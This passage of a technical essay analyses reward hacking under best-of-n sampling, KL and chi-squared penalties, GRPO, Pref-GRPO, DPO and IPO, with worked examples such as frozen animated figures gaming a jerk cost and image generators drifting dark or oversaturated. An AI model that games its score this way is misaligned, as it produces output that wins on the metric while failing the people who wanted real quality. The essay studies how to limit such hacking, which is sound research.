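where $R$ is the largest possible quality. The first term is the risk of drawing nothing good, which shrinks with more samples. The second is the damage from errors in the score, and it grows with them.

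The second term follows from the $n$-fold bound. Best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, so the average squared error grows by at most a factor of $n$, and the typical error by at most $\sqrt n$. The same $n$ therefore limits both how far best-of-n can move from the model and how much it can increase the error.

With $R=1$, $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants, the sum is smallest near $n=250$, at about 0.24. At $n=10{,}000$ it is above 1, which is the whole range of quality, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases the loss itself grows like $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, so the growth is not just a result of a loose bound.

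They also prove that for any method that works from samples and scores, there are cases where the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which is about 0.011 with the same numbers. Best-of-n can't always get its shortfall down to this limit, even with the best choice of $n$. It comes close when coverage is uniform, meaning that $\pi^*$ makes no output more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting model does. Tasks where an answer is either right or wrong meet this condition whenever right answers are reasonably common among the starting model's samples.

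Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute judging methods by average true quality. If people only compare outputs in pairs, nobody observes a numerical true quality, and an average of such numbers means little. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the chosen output is truly better than a fresh sample from the starting model, and they measure a score's error by how often it orders two ordinary samples wrongly. By these measures, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal. This supports ranking, although large values of $n$ still cause reward hacking in their setting. The frozen figure shows how that can happen. A score with this flaw would misorder only about two ordinary pairs in a million and so look nearly perfect, but best-of-a-million would return a frozen figure 63% of the time.

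### When errors in the score have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Incomes are an example, since one person may earn more than everyone else in the room combined. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the effect of a KL penalty when a score is the sum of true quality and an error with such a tail. They proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence with no gain in true quality.

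The construction is simple. Suppose the probability that an output scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion samples and average 15,000. Change the model so that they occur once in a thousand and leave everything else in proportion. The average score rises by about 15. The divergence is roughly

$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\approx 0.02\text{ nats},$$

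because only one output in a thousand has changed. If the enormous scores are errors, true quality has stayed where it was. Pushing the threshold above 10,000 makes the divergence smaller still. With a light-tailed score this trick fails, because extreme scores are then so rare that the model pays too much divergence for each of them.

The construction makes some outputs a billion times as likely, which best-of-n can't do with fewer than a billion samples. The objection is therefore much stronger against a KL penalty than against ranking. The construction is also another case where two models at the same small distance from the original model differ greatly in what they can do.

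Heavy-tailed errors still limit what ranking can gain. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to selecting the best of many samples. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because extremely high scores then almost always come from large errors, which are unrelated to quality.

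The effect is easy to compute if true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of samples carry an error that is unrelated to quality and far larger than any difference in quality. The table gives the average true quality of the winner. In the third column, the errors have a heavy tail, so the largest is usually much larger than the next. In the last column, all errors are the same size.

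| Samples ranked | No errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

With 16 samples, the errors do little damage because 85% of the time no sample has one. With 1,000 samples, about ten have errors, and one of those ten wins. If the errors are all the same size, the winner is the one with the highest true quality, and the gain returns. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the sample with the largest error wins, and it is no better than a random sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further selection starts to lower true quality the hacking threshold. In the heavy-tailed column, this threshold is a little over 20 samples.

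Even in that column, the top-ranked sample is on average no worse than an unselected one, so ranking wastes effort but does no harm. Ranking does harm only when the errors favor bad outputs, as they do with jerk. A jerk score can't exceed zero, so it has no heavy upper tail. The frozen figure is dangerous because it gets the best score despite its very low quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and they show that without independence even light-tailed errors can cancel all the gain.

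Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem for current learned scores. They tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, on tens of thousands of token sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A language model that produced the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from its starting point, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Other scores may behave differently, and they give financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed reward.

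### Giving other methods the same limit

If the protection comes from a cap on how much more likely an output can become, a developer should be able to impose the cap without ranking anything. Huang and colleagues do this by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(C-1)$ when $C$ compares the new model with the starting model. The best model under this penalty is

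$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$. Under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

In the example where a KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ allowed the model to produce frozen figures 95% of the time, a chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ makes them only 17.7 times as likely as in the starting model, or about one in 57,000. Best-of-18 would give a similar rate. The penalty for producing only frozen figures would be $13.8\beta$ under KL and about $500{,}000\beta$ under chi-squared. The model with the chi-squared penalty is about as safe as ranking samples, even though its objective uses the full size of the score.

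Huang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by drawing many answers from a frozen model and accepting each with a probability based on the formula. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, guarantees a level of quality however many samples it draws. They compared it with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using four reward models to score the answers. Each entry gives the change in accuracy, in percent, for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, first with best-of-8,192 and then with InferenceTimePessimism.

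| Reward model (size) | GSM8K, school mathematics | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH, advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

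With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse on GSM8K than taking the first one. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the new method, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a very large value for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a tuned $n$ mostly did as well or better in these experiments, or needed fewer samples.

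A gentler change is to pick one of the $n$ samples at random, with better-scoring samples more likely to be chosen. The $n$-fold bound still applies because the output is still one of the $n$ samples. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in theory and in experiments that this reduces reward hacking, especially when the score is a poor measure of quality.

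Reinforcement learning can also carry a limit on where it goes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, restrict a language model to text that resembles the training data of its reward model. They estimate $b(a\mid s)$, the probability that the word or word fragment $a$ follows the text $s$ in that data. Reinforcement learning needs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to expect after choosing $a$, and they change the rule that updates it:

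$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if } b(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the standard rule, in which $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $a'$ is the next choice, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The second line gives all unsupported choices the lowest possible value, so the model learns to avoid those choices. Supported choices keep their ordinary value, and the model can move any distance among them.

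To test whether the boundary matters, Dai and colleagues compared the reward model's preferences with those of a stronger model that stood in for human judgment. The two agreed 75.9% of the time on answers made only of supported choices, but only 58.1% of the time on answers with at least one unsupported choice, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced more unsupported answers as training went on. The new rule reduced their number, and the method was better than the alternatives tested at preventing the score from rising when quality did not.

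This boundary is harder to draw for a programmatic cost, which has no training data. A developer could use recorded human motion, but people in recordings often stand still, so the boundary would have to depend on the prompt to rule out a frozen figure when the prompt asks for a walk. The rule also treats a one-in-a-million choice the same as one that occurs half the time, as long as both are supported. Best-of-n treats them differently, because a one-in-a-million output is still rare after a single round with 16 samples.

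## The view that a ranking protects by hiding the size of the score

A model's samples seldom include a rare flawed output because their reach is limited. A second explanation is that ranking limits the credit such an output gets when it does appear. A ranking records only that the output came first, so an exploit that scores a hundred times better than its rivals gets the same credit as an output that barely wins.

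Let $c$ be the cost and $g$ any increasing function. Then

$$g(c(y))<g(c(y'))\quad\text{exactly when}\quad c(y)<c(y'),$$

so replacing $c$ with $g(c)$ leaves every ranking unchanged. A developer could rank walks by jerk, by its logarithm or by its tenth power, and best-of-n would return the same walk each time. DPO would train on the same pairs. REINFORCE would behave differently under each version of the cost, and so would the gradient method of Clark and colleagues, because these transformations change the sizes and slopes that the two methods use.

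GRPO falls in between. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of its use outside language models, give the weight of sample $i$ in a group of $G$ samples with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves these weights unchanged, and so does adding a constant. Taking a logarithm or a power changes them.

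The formula also limits how much one sample can count. The weights add up to 0 and their squares add up to $G$. If one weight is $a$, the others add up to $-a$, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

In a group of eight, no sample can have a weight above $\sqrt7$, or 2.65, however high its score.

GRPO then maximizes the average over the group of

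$$\min\!\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),$$

often with a KL penalty. Here $\rho_i$ is the sample's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model produced it, and the clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once a sample with a positive weight has become $1+\epsilon$ times as likely, making it more likely brings no further gain until the model draws new samples.

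### One exploit among eight samples

Suppose seven samples in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth, an exploit, scores 100. The average is 12.5, so REINFORCE with the average subtracted gives the exploit a weight of 87.5 and each other sample −12.5. If the exploits in other groups score 10, this group has ten times as much influence on the update as each of those groups. GRPO gives the exploit a weight of 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, and each other sample −0.38. It would give the same weights if the exploit scored 1 or a million.

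A sample's win rate is the share of the other samples in its group that it beats. The exploit has a win rate of 1, and the other seven samples are tied with each other. If a developer feeds win rates into the GRPO formula in place of scores, the exploit's weight is again 2.65. In this group, ranking adds no protection beyond what the normalization already provides.

The result changes when the ordinary samples differ from one another. The table includes a group in which the ordinary samples score 1 to 7, and a third group in which all eight scores are nearly equal, from 0.501 to 0.508 in steps of 0.001. The last row gives the first DPO update with $\beta=0.1$. Its absolute size means little, because changing the learning rate can rescale it.

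| Method | Seven at 0, exploit at 100: exploit / others | Seven at 1 to 7, exploit at 100: exploit / next best | Scores from 0.501 to 0.508: best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus average | 87.5 / −12.5 | 84 / −9 | 0.0035 / −0.0035 |
| GRPO on scores | 2.65 / −0.38 | 2.64 / −0.28 | 1.53 / −1.53 |
| GRPO on win rates | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.53 / 1.09 | 1.53 / −1.53 |
| DPO on the best and worst | 0.05 / −0.05 for one, 0 for six | 0.05 / 0 | 0.05 / −0.05 |

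In the middle column, GRPO on scores makes the best ordinary sample less likely, because the exploit raises the group's average far above that sample's score, and the exploit receives all of the upward push. Win rates give positive weights to the top four samples, so the exploit receives 44% of the total upward push. Ranking has this advantage only when it uses the order of the whole group. With a pair made of the best and worst samples, the exploit again receives all of the upward push.

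### Eight nearly equal scores

In the last column of the table, the gaps between scores might be only measurement noise. Subtracting the average gives the best sample a weight of 0.0035, so the group hardly affects the model. GRPO and win rates both raise that weight to 1.53, more than 400 times as much, because normalization and ranking both discard how small the gaps were.

Purely random noise does limited damage because it favors different outputs in different groups and mostly averages out, but a small consistent bias adds up. If a score adds 0.001 for darker images, the darkest of several otherwise equal images ranks first in every such group, and the ranking treats that 0.001 lead the same as a large one.

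*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to this kind of inflation. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, so a reward model gives them almost identical scores. GRPO then divides the small gaps between scores by a small standard deviation, and the model optimizes for differences that have little to do with quality. The paper calls the inflated weights an "illusory advantage".

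One derivation gives a gradient whose size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. This would make updates larger as scores come closer together. But the derivation holds the gaps between scores fixed while $\sigma_r$ shrinks, and in practice the two shrink together. The squared weights always add up to $G$, the number of samples in the group, so a group with nearly tied scores gets an update of ordinary size when it should get a tiny one.

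### What Pref-GRPO changed

Wang and colleagues replace each image's score with its win rate. A separate model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares the images in pairs and picks the better one in each. The win rates are then normalized as usual in GRPO. With eight images, no ties and consistent judgments, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the top image's weight is always 1.53. Win rates do vary more within a group than tightly clustered scores, as Wang and colleagues say, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. The win rates are still evenly spaced, which prevents all the credit from going to an outlier.

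The experiments used the image generator FLUX.1-dev, with 5,000 training prompts and eight images per prompt. Ordinary GRPO on two learned scores led to visible hacking. With HPSv2, image quality collapsed at around step 160, and colors became heavily oversaturated while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 scores also varied less within groups, which fits the explanation, although two reward models are a small sample. Adding a score for how well images match their prompts to HPSv2 reduced the hacking but did not end it.

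Pref-GRPO avoided both styles and did better on tests of whether images match their prompts. The main test, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and is judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of a sample of judgments. Pref-GRPO scored 69.46 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.62 for GRPO using UnifiedReward scores. The largest gains were in rendering text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and in logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09.

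That comparison changes two things, because Pref-GRPO ranks the samples and also uses a different judge. Wang and colleagues partly separated these changes with another run that computed win rates from the original UnifiedReward scores.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
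| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 1.44 |

Switching from scores to their order accounts for about an eighth of the gain on UniGenBench (0.70 of 5.84 points) and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the new judge, so most of the improvement attributed to pairwise training on these benchmarks is due to better judgments.

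The evidence on hacking is more favorable to ranking. Wang and colleagues report that win rates computed from the same scores already removed much of the drift toward dark images. The model trained on win rates also reached a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores themselves, so less progress on the score does not explain the reduced drift. However, the researchers judged the drift from example images and report no measurement of it.

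Another experiment added errors to the comparisons by flipping each result with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Random flips preserve the average order because the best image still wins 90% of its comparisons. A judge that consistently preferred dark images would be a harder test because its errors would all favor the same kind of image.

Other researchers explain the same kind of hacking differently and keep the size of the score. Liu and colleagues, who developed GRPO-Guard, attribute it to the clipping step. During training the ratios $\rho_i$ drift below 1, so a clipping range centered on 1 no longer restrains the updates properly. GRPO-Guard re-centers the ratios. GARDO penalizes images on which the reward model is uncertain, and DDRL keeps the generator close to real data. If these methods work as described, hiding the size of the score is only one of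 several ways to reduce hacking.

### Routing and scheduling, where the cost is the aim

A cleaner test of what ranking does would use a cost without flaws. The traveling salesman problem comes close to providing one. The task is to find the shortest closed tour through a set of points, and a program can compute the length of any tour exactly, so a tour that scores well is a good tour. Since there is almost nothing to hack, any gain from ranking must come from something other than protection against hacking.

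Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, trained neural networks to construct such tours one stop at a time. For each problem they sampled several tours $\tau$ from the current network and compared them by length. For a shorter tour $\tau_w$ and a longer tour $\tau_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log\pi_\theta(\tau_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_l\mid x)]\big),$$

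where $\alpha$ is a constant. This is the DPO loss without a starting model, so nothing anchors the network. The researchers point out that the comparisons stay the same under any change of scale or shift in the score.

They replaced REINFORCE with this loss in several existing systems and kept the network designs. The table shows how much longer the resulting routes were than those of strong conventional solvers. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds vehicles that can carry only a limited load. The number after each problem's name is the number of stops.

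| System | Problem | REINFORCE | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | Traveling salesman, 20 | 0.28% | 0.33% |
| Attention Model | Traveling salesman, 100 | 3.40% | 2.86% |
| POMO | Traveling salesman, 100 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Pointerformer | Traveling salesman, 100 | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Sym-NCO | CVRP, 100 | 2.07% | 1.88% |
| POMO | CVRP, 100 | 1.76% | 1.37% |

Preference training did better on nearly all of the larger problems and was also faster. With POMO and Sym-NCO, 80 passes of preference training gave about the same quality as 200 passes of REINFORCE. On a factory scheduling problem with 100 jobs, the average completion time fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 91.1.

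Pan and colleagues offer two reasons. First, as a network improves, its tours become similar in length, so the REINFORCE weights shrink and learning slows. A comparison between tours of length 7.79 and 7.80 still produces a full-strength update. Magnifying small differences this way turns noise into a training signal for images, but it is useful here because the shorter tour really is better. Second, their loss comes from an objective that rewards variety, and early in training their networks did try a wider range of tours. Pointerformer already normalizes its rewards and still improved with their loss, which suggests that shrinking weights are only part of the explanation.

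Ranking can therefore improve results just by making optimization work better, so some of the gain it brings to an image or motion model may not be evidence that ranking resists hacking.

### Putting the size back

If the cost is accurate, its size should be useful, and several other methods for routing and scheduling use it. For example, *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs the best solution in a group with several worse ones. It multiplies the difference in average log-probability by the ratio of the two costs, so a schedule that takes 10% longer than the best one gets a factor of 1.1.

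Removing that factor made little difference. On the hardest of three sets of scheduling problems, the average gap to the best-known schedules rose from 13.8% to 14.1%, and on the easiest it stayed at 2.9%. The choice of samples mattered more. When Liao and colleagues trained on only the 16 best of 256 schedules, the gap on the hardest set was 15.6%, compared with 13.3% when they picked 16 spread evenly over the ranking. The network apparently learned less from pairs of nearly equal schedules, even though the program had ordered them correctly.

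Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *APO2CS*, object more directly that a win-or-lose label discards how much better one solution is. They define $\hat\gamma$ as the gap between two solutions divided by the largest gap in the group, and the strength of the push on a pair becomes

$$\alpha\,(1+\hat\gamma)\Big[1-\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log\pi_\theta(\tau_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_l\mid x)]+\beta\hat\gamma\big)\Big].$$

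In this formula, $\beta$ sets how much the gap matters and is unrelated to a KL penalty. A larger gap increases the first factor and decreases the second. If both solutions are equally likely, the pair with the largest gap gets a push only 8% stronger than a near tie does when $\beta=1$, and less than half as strong when $\beta=2$.

Adding the gap in this way reduced the excess length of 50-stop tours from 0.51% to 0.33%, and of 100-stop tours from 0.59% to 0.36%. But the version without gaps was a weak baseline, which makes the comparison less convincing. In Yang and colleagues' main results, the method of Pan and colleagues reached 0.17% on 100-stop tours using only win-or-lose labels. Yang and colleagues' complete method reached 0.10%, but it also compares partly built tours.

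*SSPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to reinforcement learning on the actual costs. It subtracts a weighted average of the other solutions' costs from each solution's cost, with more weight on solutions that differ in structure. The paper compares this method with Liao and colleagues' preference training and with RLOO, which subtracts a plain average of the other costs. On 100-stop tours, preference training had a gap of 0.48% and RLOO 1.32%. On a facility-location problem, RLOO did better, with a gap of 2.64% against 7.31% for preference training. SSPO did best on both problems.

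Li and colleagues conclude that concentrating on the best solution helps with tours but traps the network when good solutions are more varied. Their results for POMO cast doubt on this. POMO subtracts the average of the whole group, so with 256 samples its weights equal those of RLOO multiplied by 255/256. The two methods should therefore perform alike, but on facility location POMO had a gap of 7.34% and RLOO had 2.64%. Something other than how the methods use the cost must have caused that difference, perhaps that POMO starts each solution from a different point, and it may have affected the other comparisons too.

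### When ranks did worse than scores

A comparison in document parsing better isolates the effect of the spacing between scores. In *DocPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that converts images of text, tables and formulas into machine-readable form. A program compares each output with a correct answer and gives it a score $M$ from 0 to 1. $M$ is close to the true aim, although the researchers acknowledge that a model could still game it. They transformed the scores in one of four ways before normalizing them.

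| Transformation | What replaces the score $M$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank within the group | Evenly spaced values, from 1 for the best output to 0 for the worst | 88.32 |
| Margin | 0 for scores up to 0.8, then a straight line rising to 1 | 90.53 |
| Sigmoid | An S-shaped curve that is steepest at 0.8 | 91.05 |
| Power | $M^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ rising from 1 toward 9 | 92.18 |

All of these transformations keep the outputs in the same order, except that the margin creates ties among scores below 0.8. The difference of almost four points between ranks and powers must therefore come from the spacing between scores, which a method based only on order cannot use. The power transformation widens gaps near the top. With $\gamma=9$, scores of 0.98 and 0.99 become 0.83 and 0.91.

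One likely reason for the poor result with ranks is that they also hide how bad an output is, which is the reverse of the exploit example. Suppose seven outputs score between 0.990 and 0.996, and an eighth has a broken table and scores 0.40. GRPO on the scores gives the broken output a weight of −2.65 and all the others small positive weights. Ranks give the broken output −1.53 and the nearly perfect output at 0.990 −1.09, so the model learns to avoid both almost equally. The comparison didn't include untransformed scores, so it doesn't show whether ranks are also worse than ordinary GRPO.

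Discarding the size of the score loses useful information when the score is accurate. It helps only when large differences are more likely to be errors than real improvements.

### If the exploit ranks first

The main objection to this explanation is that a ranking still rewards an exploit that comes first. In the group of eight, the exploit has the highest weight under all four methods. Hiding the size of its lead changes how fast the model moves toward the exploit, but not the direction.

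A ranking also does not change what unlimited training would produce. A win rate against a fixed set of opponents is a score with a maximum of 1, so the earlier argument about average scores applies to it. The best model produces only outputs that beat every opponent, which are the frozen figures when walks are ranked by jerk.

The size of the score matters more when training includes a KL penalty. Suppose the score is the win rate $w$ against samples from the starting model. These win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the standard formula for the best penalized model makes a top-ranked output more likely by a factor of

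$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{w/\beta}\,dw}=\frac{1}{\beta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})}.$$

With $\beta=0.3$ the factor is about 3.5. A figure that froze once in a million samples would freeze 3.5 times in a million, however low its jerk. With raw costs of 5 and 0 and the same $\beta$, the best model froze 95% of the time, and changing the units of jerk would have changed that percentage completely. If the opponents come from the model in training, as in Pref-GRPO, the factor can be larger but stays below $e^{1/\beta}$, or 28. That upper limit applies to any score between 0 and 1, so the protection comes from the bounded range and the penalty together, and a developer can have it without ranking.

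Hiding large leads helps less with jerk than with most costs, because jerk can't fall below zero, which limits how far ahead a frozen figure can be in the raw score. Small leads are a more common danger, since a frozen figure may never appear among the samples, but almost every group contains a walk that is slightly slower than the rest. A walk played 1% slower has about 3% less jerk, so it always ranks above an otherwise identical walk. With a typical cost of 5, the difference in raw score is only 0.15, which would barely affect the model, but a ranking counts it as a full win.

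## The view that ranking is the same optimization in a smaller dose

A third explanation for the apparent safety of ranking is that ranking and direct minimization are the same optimization, and that ranking does less damage only because developers usually stop it sooner. A ranking that always favors the slightly slower walk, for example, pushes a motion model in the same direction as the cost does. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the DPO loss from the KL-penalized objective of reinforcement learning, so in theory the two methods have the same best model.

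### One optimum for two methods

For one prompt $x$, let $J(\pi)$ be the penalized objective, which is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Let $\pi^*$ be the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the score over $\beta$, so that $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

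where $\rho^*(y)$ is the output's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the starting model.

Putting this expression for $r$ into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model.

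DPO uses the same relation in reverse. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives an 88% chance of winning. Replacing each score by its expression in terms of $\pi^*$ makes $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, because both outputs answer the same prompt:

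$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_w)-\beta\log\rho^*(y_l)\big).$$

The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ and minimize the negative logarithm of this probability over the observed comparisons. This negative logarithm is the DPO loss, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation. The trained model implies a score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, although the developer never computes one.

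*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which the two methods share this optimum. The Bradley–Terry model must describe the comparisons exactly, and the score that penalized reinforcement learning maximizes must be the one that best fits those comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every output the starting model can produce, because the DPO loss contains no information about outputs that never appear in a pair.

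Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, dispute the equivalence. They show that training on a fixed set of pairs adds a term to the loss, which vanishes only if the pairs come from the model in its current state. They conclude that DPO optimizes toward a different model. But two different losses can have the same minimum, and $\pi^*$ minimizes both of these if the network can match every comparison and the pairs cover every output. Usually the network can't match every comparison, so it fits the common pairs best, and the source of the pairs then affects the result.

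### Best-of-n as a penalized optimum

Best-of-n has no loss and no $\beta$, yet it produces almost the same distribution. Let $u$ again be an output's position in the starting model's ranking, from 0 to 1, which is also its win rate against that model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at position $u$ by

$$n\,u^{n-1}=n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}.$$

This is the reweighted optimum when the score is $\log u$, the logarithm of the win rate, and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Best-of-16 therefore solves the penalized objective exactly for this score, with $\beta=1/15$.

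Using the win rate itself as the score changes little. At the same KL divergence as best-of-16, the penalized optimum beats a fresh sample from the starting model 94.13% of the time, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) cites a general version of this result by Gui and colleagues, who found that best-of-n and penalized reinforcement learning reach nearly the same win rate at a given KL divergence.

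The match holds for win rates but not for raw costs. In the earlier jerk example, the penalized optimum at $\beta=0.3$ nearly always froze, while best-of-16 almost never did. Best-of-n optimizes lightly for rank, and optimizing for rank can differ greatly from optimizing for the cost.

Fine-tuning on winners also has a fixed dose. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model fitted exactly to the winners of pairs has a win rate over the starting model of

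$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $u$ varies over the starting model's outputs. If a program ranks the outputs without ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is two thirds. More training on the same winners can't raise it further, as long as the network only reproduces their distribution. DPO has no such ceiling.

### When a program supplies the labels

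Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse output sometimes wins, as it does when people disagree. A program that compares two jerk values gives the same answer every time, so the same output wins with probability 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a win probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap between the scores, because $\sigma$ reaches 1 only at infinity. The reweighted optimum then gives the losing output zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

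A single pair is enough to show this. Suppose a model can produce only two walks, with costs of 3 and 5, and starts with even odds between them. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the odds of the better walk over the worse one. The DPO loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal L(h)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal L}{dh}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The slope is negative at every finite $h$, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the odds grow. The table compares the probability of the better walk at the optimum of each of four objectives.

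| $\beta$ | Penalized reinforcement learning on the costs | DPO if the better walk wins 80% of comparisons | DPO if it always wins | IPO if it always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.0% | 53.5% | 100% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% | 99.3% |

A large $\beta$ keeps the model near even odds when it trains on the costs themselves or on noisy comparisons. With consistent comparisons, $\beta$ affects only how quickly DPO approaches 100%. The cost gap of 2 would have limited how far the model moved, but ranking discards the size of the gap. This removes a safeguard here, although the previous explanation counted hiding the size of the score as a protection.

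The same happens when a program ranks more than two outputs. The loss approaches zero only as each output becomes infinitely more likely than the ones ranked below it, which puts all the probability on the output with the lowest cost. Among the ranked outputs, DPO at $\beta=10$ has the same solution as direct minimization with no penalty.

Human labels can also cause the problem when there are few of them. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three people will all choose it 51% of the time, and their labels will then look as consistent as a program's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the problem is less severe in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback because it trains a separate reward model, which in practice underfits and keeps the gaps finite.

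They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log\rho_w-\log\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The IPO loss has a minimum at a finite gap, as the last column of the table shows. Like DPO, IPO learns only from the order, so the runaway growth comes from the logistic form of the DPO loss. A developer can avoid that growth and still use ranking.

With DPO itself, the developer has to stop training early enough. The number of steps and the learning rate then limit the optimization, as $\beta$ does in the penalized objective. This fits the idea that the amount of optimization is what matters.

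### A loss that fixes only a ratio

Even with a finite gap, the model's output probabilities can still drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its starting value. The same is true of DPO, which is why both walks in the earlier example could lose probability while the loss improved.

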